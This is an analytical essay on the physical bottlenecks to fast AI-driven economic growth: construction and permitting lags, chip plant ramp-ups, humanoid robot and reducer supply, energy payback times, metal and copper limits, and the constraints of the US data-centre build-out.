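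The lag is also shorter than the construction time, because builders don't buy everything on the first day. If a builder spends money evenly over a one-year project, the average dollar is spent six months before the project is finished. Binder's six-month lag therefore corresponds to a construction time of one year. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish the same buildings in three to six months.

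### How long projects take

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of fast construction. Binder says it was built in 168 days. In their Epoch AI study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) count eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. They think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint, although most factories there take 10 to 12 months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes at least two years. Converting an existing factory is faster. Ford switched a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

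Construction times are better documented for chip plants than for most other projects. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) analyzes about 635 plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when it was 675 days in China and 642 in Taiwan.

The figures for power plants and mines are rougher. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates two to three years for a power plant or a very large data center. Counting Atoms (2026), a website by the head of a machining-software company, gives longer times for copper mines.

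| Project | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 8 months | Groundbreaking to trial production |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | Construction and fitting out |
| Chip plant, world average, 1990–2020 | 22 months | Start of construction to first production |
| Chip plant, United States, 2010s | 30 months | Start of construction to first production |
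| Power plant or very large data center | 2–3 years | Estimated lead time |
| Expansion of a copper mine | 4–6 years | Estimated time to add supply |
| Copper mine at a new deposit | 10–15 years | Estimated time to add supply |

According to the lag equation, if a is 0.8 and all capital takes two years to build, the average lag is one year and the economy doubles in 17 months. If everything takes nine months to build, as the fastest Chinese factories do, the economy doubles in 13 months. Cutting construction time by more than 60% therefore shortens the doubling time by about a quarter, which is a useful but much smaller gain.

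### Permits, queues and building work

Construction times like VerWey's don't include the time a company spends getting permits before it can start building. According to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a group of White House advisers found that permits for larger American chip plants can take 12 to 18 months. Permits for power lines can take longer, because the lines need permission along their whole route. Developers proposed the SunZia line between New Mexico and Arizona in 2006 but did not start building it until 2023.

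AI can prepare a permit application in hours and help officials check it, but it can't make a neighbor withdraw an objection or shorten a legally required consultation period. Governments could change these rules, and differences between countries suggest how much time better rules and more experienced builders could save. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Blaschitz, of the plant builder Exyte, said that an American chip plant takes 38 months from permitting and design to the first wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut). A very large one in Taiwan took about 20 months. Human crews built both, so nearly half of the American time isn't physically necessary.

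Buyers may also have to wait for equipment. In March 2026, Counting Atoms reported waits of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and at least 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. Gas turbine manufacturers had orders through 2029.

Binder leaves these backlogs out of his lags because most of the wait is time spent in line. He estimates that a transformer takes about three months to make. But a factory that makes 100 a year and has 260 on order will keep a new customer waiting more than two and a half years. Doubling the factory's capacity would halve that wait, even if each transformer took just as long to make.

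How long one part takes to make doesn't determine how many a factory can make at once, and some explanations of long queues miss this difference. Counting Atoms attributes a seven-year backlog for gas turbines partly to their blades, each of which is a single metal crystal that takes 48 to 72 hours to solidify. But a foundry with twice as many furnaces can cast twice as many blades in the same time. Similarly, slow polishing limits how soon one mirror is ready for the machines that print advanced chips, but manufacturers can polish more mirrors at once if they have the equipment and skilled workers.

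Ignoring backlogs makes sense for an economy already growing at its maximum rate, because its transformer factories expand along with everything else. It is too optimistic for the first few years, so the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* limits each industry to its installed capacity. A shortage of transformers can last until manufacturers have built new plants, and they will build them only if they expect the orders to continue.

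Robots could do building work through the night, and factories could make large sections of a building in advance for crews to assemble on site. AI could also reduce the waiting and rework that have made construction less productive. Some steps, such as curing concrete and drying furnace linings, would still take time. But the Shanghai factory suggests that these steps need not take more than a few months, at least for an ordinary factory.

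### Ramp-ups and chip plants

A finished plant rarely runs at full output immediately. Its staff have to adjust the machines, find out why products fail and replace bad parts. SemiWiki quotes C.C. Wei, who heads the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as saying that a new chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts".

Suppose a plant takes two and a half years to build and its output then rises steadily for a year and a half. If the company spends evenly during construction, the average dollar is spent 15 months before the plant opens. The ramp-up adds about nine months, which brings the average lag between spending and output to about two years. The true lag is probably somewhat shorter, because VerWey puts the building at only 20 to 40 percent of the cost, and companies install the expensive equipment later.

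TSMC's Arizona site shows how long the whole process can take. The company announced the project in 2020. In July 2026, after five years of construction, the first plant was still increasing production, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The second plant was due to receive its equipment at the end of 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC aims to start volume production there in the second half of 2027. TSMC broke ground on the fifth plant on December 4, 2026, and by Wei's figures it would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

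*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by an engineer who works on chip yield (the share of chips that function), suggests that AI could make planning and design ten times as fast and the work of process and equipment engineers 100 to 1,000 times as fast. Plants would still be short of technicians who can repair the machines.

Production time also limits how quickly engineers can learn during the ramp-up. By Binder's figures, an advanced wafer takes about 90 days to pass through a plant, so engineers who waited for finished chips before each new change could complete only about six rounds of changes in 18 months. They can save time by testing wafers partway through and trying several changes at once, and AI could help them choose which changes to try.

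Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the lags in the different ways AI could speed up its own development. Training a new model takes about three months, while expanding chip production probably takes longest. In a discussion of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another version of the first part of his series, Binder addressed whether the chip production lag would hold back the rest of the economy. He said that chip plants are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so the economy could make up for their long lead times by building more of them.

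The arithmetic supports him once growth is under way. If the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year, a plant that takes four years to reach full output has to serve an economy 11 times as large as when work on the plant began. Investment in chip plants therefore has to be 11 times as high as it would be without the delay. If it would otherwise be 0.5 percent of all investment, it becomes about 5 percent, which is affordable. But building more plants can't help during the first four years, when the supply of chips depends mostly on plants that companies have already begun and on how much more they can get out of existing ones.

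### How fast robot production could grow

Robots are easier to make than chips, and a sudden improvement in their abilities could create enormous demand for them. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could respond, starting from output in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
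| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoids is the least reliable, because output is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, but it has continued so far. If output doubles every six months, 16,000 humanoids in 2025 imply about 21,000 in the first half of 2026. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other international counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000. Chinese industry groups counted more, one over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone and another over 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The groups probably count different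 machines as humanoids.

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to judge how much a surge in demand could speed up growth. The table shows the factor by which output multiplied each year before and after each surge began. The last column divides the "after" factor by the "before" factor.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
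| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, drawn from the cases they consider most comparable. This leaves out rubber and drones, so the true uncertainty is wider. Applied to robots, the range gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for established types such as drones.

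Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, which sped up production. Robot companies could convert car factories too, but only with the owners' consent. But robots that could do most manual work might be worth far more to investors than any product in the table. Even in wartime, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

### Factories, reducers and the outlook for 2030

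Building enough robot factories looks manageable. Denain and Rivière use the planned output of one American plant to estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 workers could build these factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

Parts are a bigger problem, especially precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger rotation at the joint. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, of which six are typically planetary. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year. If all of them went to humanoids, companies could make 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit.

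Other parts would run short later. Existing supplies of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and supplies of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Cameras and batteries are plentiful. Robots with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers. Simpler hands might be enough for warehouses, where better software can partly make up for their lower dexterity.

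Making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking, so reducer makers can expand faster than chipmakers. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. They ask how many robots the world could make a year by the end of 2030 if the surge came at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | High end |
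|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million, if things go unusually well |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million, plausible but near the limit of reducer supply |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion, which looks hard |

The wartime comparison alone gave 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower figures account for the shortage of reducers and for a first year that companies would spend mostly building factories.

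Even ten million humanoid robots a year would be a small addition to the world's workforce. If each ran around the clock, it would work as many hours as about 4.4 people. One year's output would therefore add the equivalent of 44 million workers, or about 1.2 percent of a world workforce of roughly 3.6 billion.

### AI managers and robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. Both assumptions make their estimates more cautious than estimates for a world with very capable AI would be.

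Better management could raise humanoid output before 2030. Suppose companies make 200,000 humanoids a year when demand surges, spend twelve months building factories, and then take two years to raise annual output to 7.5 million. If AI cut construction time to six months and output then grew at the same pace, it would reach about 19 million a year by the end of 2030. But that would require 37 times today's supply of reducers, more than Denain and Rivière think plausible. AI managers would also have to speed up reducer production or find designs that need fewer reducers.

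Forethought thinks better planning could triple factory output. If that held for factories that make reducers, the precision gears in robot joints, existing plants could supply enough for 1.5 million humanoids a year instead of 500,000. The gain may be smaller for these gears, because AI can keep a grinding machine busy for more hours but can't necessarily make it grind faster.

Figure, an American robot maker, says its factory can now complete a robot every hour, or almost 9,000 a year if it never stops. The hardest part of the ramp-up was raising the share of good products and shortening each step, which included checking the quality of parts from hundreds of suppliers. Much of this is cognitive work that AI might help with, though it also depends on inspecting real parts.

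Robots that build robots would change the 2030 figures less than one might expect, because factory labor does not limit production. In the example with human managers, companies would have made about a million humanoids by the end of 2029. Fewer than one in 20 of them, working around the clock, could replace everyone needed to build and run factories that make ten million humanoids a year. More robots would help only if they shortened construction or expanded the supply of parts.

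Figure's *BotQ* describes plans to use the company's own humanoids on its assembly line. It also describes a redesign that reduces the number of parts and the amount of slow machining, which can raise output even without robot workers.

Robot labor matters more once robot production is much larger. Making tens of millions of robots a year would require more steel, motors, mines and power plants, and staffing all of these with people would draw workers away from other jobs. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up the expansion after the first few waves of production. From then on, the number of workers would no longer limit growth, but new mines and chip plants would still take years to open unless robots could also build them faster.

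## Energy and minerals

Robots could work around the clock, but every mine, smelter and solar farm they build takes energy and metal. An economy that doubles every year has to double its supply of both, and it uses part of its energy to build more power plants.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it has to run to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar farm takes 10 gigawatt-hours to build and produces 5 gigawatt-hours a year, its payback time is two years.

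Suppose an economy gets all its energy from such farms. Let P be the power they produce and T their payback time. If all the energy goes into building more farms, power grows according to

P′ = P/T

The maximum growth rate is therefore 1/T, or 0.5 a year when T is two years, and the economy takes at least 17 months to double. A real economy also needs energy for other things, and if only half its energy goes into new farms, the limit falls to 0.25 a year. Cheap robots and better planning can't raise this limit unless they reduce the energy needed to build a farm or increase the energy it produces.

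The same reasoning applies to any industry that uses its own product, such as steel. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry would take to produce enough to replace its own capital, including the capital its suppliers use. He assumes full automation, plants that run day and night, and no spending on things that only people need. He leaves construction delays for later. In the last column of the table, electricity from today's large solar farms replaces fossil fuels.

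| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Energy production has the longest payback time in both columns. With today's energy sources, its payback time is only slightly longer than that of machine tools. With solar power the difference is large, and the economy takes at least 17 months to double instead of seven. The whole economy grows more slowly than any one industry's payback time would allow, because all its industries have to expand together.

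In Binder's model, making energy free raises the growth rate with today's methods only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. With energy free, machine tools and steel limit growth.

### A solar system designed to last one year

Most of the material in a modern solar panel helps it survive outdoors for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder used Claude to help design a solar power system on this principle, with as little material as possible. The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, which robots roll out and staple to the ground.

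A square meter of this film takes about 4.1 million joules to make. At a sunny site it generates an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it produces that much energy in about 1.2 days. A complete system also needs cables, power converters, batteries for the night and, in Binder's main example, a 1,000-kilometer transmission line. With these included, the system takes 10.4 days to produce the energy used to make it, and electrical equipment accounts for nearly two-thirds of that time.

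The factories that make all this take energy to build too. A slowly growing economy can spread that energy over decades of production, but when the economy doubles in weeks, most factories are only weeks old. Binder therefore writes the payback time as

T = T₀ + g · S

where T₀ is the 10.4 days, g is the growth rate, and S, which is 154 days squared, measures the energy it takes to build the factories. At the maximum growth rate g equals 1/T, which gives

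S · g² + T₀ · g = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise the doubling time to 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the doubling time would be 32 days, not counting these delays.

The design depends on several things that nobody has yet achieved at scale:

- The film uses two layers of perovskites, crystals that absorb light well even when they are very thin. Such cells have reached 28 percent efficiency in laboratories. Binder assumes 25 percent for mass-produced panels that last a year outdoors.
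- The batteries store energy by turning iron oxide into iron. Their catalyst has to last a year, or 8,760 hours, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours.
- Robots build most of the factories in two to three weeks.
- There is almost no dead time in the supply chain, because the factories stand next to one another and pass materials on immediately.

The result is not very sensitive to the last two assumptions. Binder finds that the doubling time stays below about a month even with 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain. If each factory took eight months to build and used energy evenly over that time, the equation would give a doubling time of about 40 days.

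Ordinary learning would take much longer to reach such short payback times. Today's panels repay their energy in about a year. At a learning rate of 20 percent, close to solar's historical rate for costs, cutting that to 10.4 days would take about 16 doublings of cumulative production. Binder reaches 10.4 days mainly by accepting a short panel life and using far less material.

Binder's result is an upper limit for the energy supply, and the rest of the economy may not keep up. He doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, but he thinks vehicles, robots and chips might, because they have longer supply chains. Growth this fast also couldn't last. Covering all the land on Earth with the film would provide about 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times what the world uses now. At 16 days per doubling, the economy would reach that limit in less than five months.

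### Steel and aluminum near their physical limits

Iron and aluminum ores contain oxygen, and removing it takes a minimum amount of energy that depends only on the ore and the finished metal. AI might discover a better process, but no process can use less than this minimum.

Aluminum smelters use an electric current to remove the oxygen from aluminum oxide. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017) estimates how much energy this step takes.

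| Aluminum electrolysis | Kilowatt-hours per kilogram | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Typical American plant, 2010 | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| Best existing technology | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Technologies under development, if they work | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Thermodynamic minimum | 6.0 | 1 |

Steelmaking has a similar margin for saving energy. *Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (Fruehan et al., 2000) calculates that making liquid steel from pure ore takes at least 8.6 gigajoules per tonne. The industry used about 50 gigajoules per tonne in the 1960s and 21 in 2024, according to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*. Another fall of the same proportion would bring the figure to about 8.8, just above the minimum. This comparison is rough, because the industry figure covers more than making liquid steel from ore. Fruehan and colleagues also found that blast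 furnaces, which use most of the energy, took 13 to 14 gigajoules per tonne of iron, against a minimum of 9.8.

These limits leave little room for learning. If energy use fell 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, the best aluminum plants would reach the minimum after three doublings and the average steelmaker after four, while a thousandfold expansion takes ten doublings. Binder notes that plants closer to the minimum usually need more elaborate and expensive equipment, so progress would probably slow earlier.

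Recycling avoids most of this energy use. Melting pure scrap steel takes at least 1.3 gigajoules per tonne, about a seventh of the minimum for making steel from ore. But a fast-growing economy has little scrap relative to its needs. If output doubles every year and products last ten years, the products that wear out this year contain about a thousandth as much metal as factories now need.

The thermodynamic limits apply to energy per kilogram of metal, so engineers can still save energy by using less metal. In Binder's solar-panel system, making every material at its thermodynamic minimum would cut the payback time from 10.4 days to 3.4, not counting the factories. This threefold gain is much smaller than the gain from making the panels thin and short-lived. AI can therefore probably save more energy by redesigning products than by improving smelters.

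### Copper from poorer ore

Copper's most common ores contain sulfur, and burning it off releases more energy than separating the metal requires, so most of the energy used to produce copper goes into digging up and crushing rock. The average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 but contains about 0.5 percent now, so a mine has to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

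Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of copper rises in proportion to the rock processed, so halving the ore grade doubles the capital needed. He also assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy twice as large would need about 800 million tonnes more. The table extends this to larger economies that use copper in the same way.

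| Size of the economy | Additional copper needed | Grade of the ore then being mined | Mining capital per tonne, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 |

Copper reserves, the amount that companies can profitably mine now, total 980 million tonnes, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Copper* (Flanagan 2026). That is enough for the first doubling. Known deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes in 2015, and geologists expected to find another 3.5 billion. Binder's figure of 2.1 billion tonnes for known deposits includes 600 million tonnes that companies had already mined.

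An economy ten times as large would therefore need more copper than all known and expected deposits contain. Binder warns that his cost estimates probably become unreliable at about that point. Below a grade of roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. It conducts 61 percent as well for the same thickness but is less than a third as dense, so an aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to match a copper one but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminum. Binder estimates that aluminum motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, though one reader objected that they would be larger but typically lighter.

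Switching from copper to aluminum cables would not use much more energy. By Binder's figures, making a kilogram of aluminum takes about twice as much energy as making a kilogram of copper, but an aluminum cable needs only half the weight of metal, so the energy per cable is about the same. Aluminum ore is also so abundant that running out is not a concern.

Poorer ores across all metals lower Binder's growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, because mining makes up only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new capital. Most of the metal is iron, whose ore grades would hardly fall.

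### Shortages before 2035

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in 2026 that the supply of newly mined copper would fall about 25 percent short of requirements in 2035. A year earlier, the IEA's *Outlook for key minerals* put the gap at 30 percent and listed declining ore grades as one reason for concern.

The IEA projection compares projected demand with the expected output of existing and announced mines, while Binder estimates how much capital copper would require once the mining industry has had time to expand. The gap in the IEA projection is the amount that companies would have to cover by 2035 through new mines, recycling or substitutes. Most new deposits could not help within those nine years, because moving from discovery to production takes about 17 years on average, according to *Acid test* (2026), a Mining.com article on the IEA's outlook.

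But the shortage does suggest that rapid growth would be hard to start. If the world's 800 million tonnes of copper in use had to grow at 0.59 a year, Binder's growth rate after accounting for delays, mines would have to supply about 640 million tonnes in the first year, compared with 23 million now. Much of today's copper is in houses, which need not multiply as fast as factories, but even half that amount would be about 14 times current output. The IEA expects supply to struggle even with demand growing only about 25 percent by 2040.

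Mines are also becoming more expensive to expand. *Acid test* reports that average copper ore grades have fallen 40 percent since 1991 and that the capital needed per unit of added capacity at existing mines has risen 65 percent since 2020. Poorer ore cannot explain such a sudden rise, so Binder's formula, which is based only on ore grade, probably understates costs in the near future. Robots could reduce some of these costs, but the formula doesn't show which ones.

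High copper prices alone would do limited damage. The IEA estimates that copper makes up 10 to 15 percent of the price of transformers and power cables. If copper tripled in price and nothing else changed, these products would cost 20 to 30 percent more. A shortage that left buyers unable to get copper at all would be more serious, at least until manufacturers redesigned their products for aluminum.

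In Binder's model of the transition, metal production doubles within months, but global mining has never expanded that quickly. A copper shortage could therefore delay the first few doublings by years, even if poorer ore costs little in the long run.

### Oil, storage and scarce elements

Oil is a tighter limit than copper. Companies have extracted about half of the 3,100 billion barrels that Binder considers recoverable. He estimates that doubling the world's capital with today's methods would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion, far more than remains.

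One reader replied that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas commercially. Binder agreed that there are plenty of substitutes and said his limit applies only to today's production methods. Coal could support many doublings, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to electricity would avoid this, and because electric motors waste less energy than engines, replacing all fossil fuels would raise electricity use by only about 42 percent. However, growth would be slower, at 0.48 a year with today's solar technology.

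Solar power also needs storage. Binder's first estimates included four hours of battery storage, and the same reader objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, and his later design stores enough energy for the night in iron batteries, which are cheap to make but lose about 45 percent of the energy they take in. He also considers a version without storage, in which factories next to the panels work only by day. That version doubles in about nine days instead of ten.

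The batteries cover a normal night but not a week of clouds or a dark winter, so the system would need more panels, longer power lines or more storage at many sites. Running only in the daytime would also be difficult for smelters, because by Binder's figures a new high-temperature plant needs one to two weeks to warm up without cracking its lining.

Some rarer elements would run short sooner than copper. If the world built 100 terawatts of Binder's solar system, five to six times its present energy use, the panels would need more iodine and cesium than known reserves contain. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater, at a higher cost, and thinks designs without cesium should be possible. His figures cover only one set of panels, and each panel lasts a year, so an economy that had stopped growing would have to recycle almost all of these elements or find the same amount again every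 year.

A shortage of an element can stop production even when manufacturers need only tiny quantities of it. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths, and some carmakers outside China had to slow or halt production. Yet the IEA estimates that rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, and that tripling their price would add 0.1 percent to its cost. Binder's model can miss such shortages because it uses industry averages.

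It is also hard to produce more of many scarce elements without producing more of other metals. Gallium, which chipmakers use, is mainly a byproduct of aluminum and zinc production, so a higher gallium price does little to increase supply. An economy that made ten times as much aluminum could recover more gallium, which would help unless its demand for gallium grew even faster.

Dysprosium, which keeps magnets strong at high temperatures, occurs with other rare earths that are much more common. Binder estimates that mines would have to extract 50 to 100 times its weight in rare earths to get enough of it, and suggests that an automated economy could stockpile or discard the rest, though this would be wasteful. Motor makers could also use ferrite magnets, which need no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

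## What the AI data-centre build-out shows

AI companies have already run into many of these limits. They are trying to build data centers faster than suppliers can provide power, equipment and chips, and they have more money to spend than almost any earlier industry. Their experience is the best current evidence of how quickly physical supply responds when buyers will pay a high price for speed.

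### The size of the build-out

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar figure of $38 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects American developers to complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. Running continuously, the first 183 gigawatts would use as much electricity as 156 million average American households, which is more households than the country has.

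At $41 billion per gigawatt, those 183 gigawatts cost about $7.5 trillion. Early spending on the later projects brings the total for 2025 to 2032 to about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6 percent of US GDP a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives averages for earlier American investment booms.

| Boom | Years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
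| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centers (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The last row is a forecast based on developers' plans, while the others show actual spending. If half of the projected spending took place, AI would average about 1.8 percent of GDP, above the highways but below the railroads. Spending is still far below the projected average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom.

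Money has not been the main obstacle so far. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026. That is more than their operations bring in, so they increasingly rely on borrowing and outside investors. Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60 percent more than in 2026 (Mills, 2026, *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*).

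### Plans and finished buildings

Much of the capacity that developers promised for 2026 will arrive late. In June, ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026) reported the investment bank Jefferies' finding that builders had started work on only about half of the American capacity due that year. Even the largest and fastest projects take most of two years, so few of those not yet started can open on time. Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) also puts the share at risk of delay at up to half. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may materialize in the near term.

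These estimates probably rely on similar lists of announced projects, which include more than anyone seriously expected to build. First-time developers account for almost half of the American pipeline, and some of them may never have had power, tenants or financing. An announced project that is delayed or never built is therefore weak evidence of a physical shortage.

Vacancy rates are better evidence because they show whether customers want more finished space than exists. Capacity in the main data center markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, and vacancy fell to 1.4 percent despite record construction, according to the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). That leaves about 150 megawatts empty, less than one 200-megawatt AI training campus needs.

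The delays are often political. Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself financially if the project is late or fails. Google stopped work on two data centers in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. More turbines or robots would not have prevented these delays, though a data center that used less power, water or land might have met less resistance.

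### Grid connections and gas turbines

Jason Tofsky of Goldman Sachs called power "probably the forever bottleneck". About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed American power plants and storage projects are waiting to connect to the grid, more than twice the capacity already installed. The median project takes about five years from application to commercial operation, while a large data center can be ready in less than two. Many of the proposed plants will never be built, so the size of the queue is a poor guide to future supply, and the five-year wait matters more.

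Developers can avoid part of this wait by generating electricity on site, often with gas turbines. That helps individual projects, but it moves demand from the queue for grid connections to the queue for turbines, which has become very long.

In October 2025, the turbine maker GE Vernova was aiming to produce 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026 and did not yet see a case for expanding further, according to Utility Dive. It shipped 5 gigawatts in that quarter, which meets the target annual rate of 20. In the same quarter it signed orders and reservations for 11 gigawatts, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). GE Vernova now has 122 gigawatts under contract, about six years of production at its current pace. In July 2026 it was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026),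 and by October it had sold slots for 2032.

The other large makers have long queues too. Jaffe (2026) gives backlogs of 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy's customers wait three years or more.

GE Vernova expects its 2026 turbine orders to cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. For AI companies, this is a small expense. An analyst estimated that American turbine orders in late 2025 cost $2,500 per kilowatt, or $2.5 billion per gigawatt. Another 50 percent would add $1.25 billion, about 3 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus.

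Waiting can cost much more. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the campus's cost, or $28 billion, and the price of a given amount of computing falls by about a third each year. A developer that has bought the chips but has to wait a year to turn them on loses roughly $9 billion of their value. It could pay more than four times the old turbine price and still lose less than it would by waiting. This helps explain why a 50 percent price increase has not shortened the queue.

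Higher prices have attracted more supply. *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Mitsubishi plans to double its manufacturing capacity. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Italian maker has returned to the American market while the three leaders expand production. If GE Vernova also doubled its output, its present backlog would take three years to clear instead of six.

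Manufacturers have reason to be careful, because a factory built for this boom will still need customers after it ends. Some of the contracts are only reservations backed by a deposit, which buyers might abandon if demand for AI fell. But Siemens Energy now thinks turbine demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Expecting a longer boom makes it easier for manufacturers to justify another production line.

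### Transformers, electricians and memory

Transformer supply is growing more slowly. Siemens Energy plans to expand its capacity by 50 percent by 2030, or about 11 percent a year. Buyers in March 2026 already faced waits of more than two years. Expanding capacity by 11 percent a year won't shorten those waits if orders grow faster.

Power infrastructure such as substations and grid connections accounts for only about 5 percent of the cost of an AI campus, but the other 95 percent is useless without it. It is a weak link within a single project, because a developer can't replace a missing transformer with more chips. Doubling the transformer's price would hardly affect the budget, but receiving it a year late could delay the entire campus.

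Builders also report shortages of workers, though it is less clear how much these shortages delay projects. An American electrician usually trains for four or five years, so higher wages can't add many newly qualified electricians before about 2030, though they can attract electricians from other building sites immediately. Builders can reduce the work on site by ordering sections of the electrical system ready-made from factories, but those factories need workers too.

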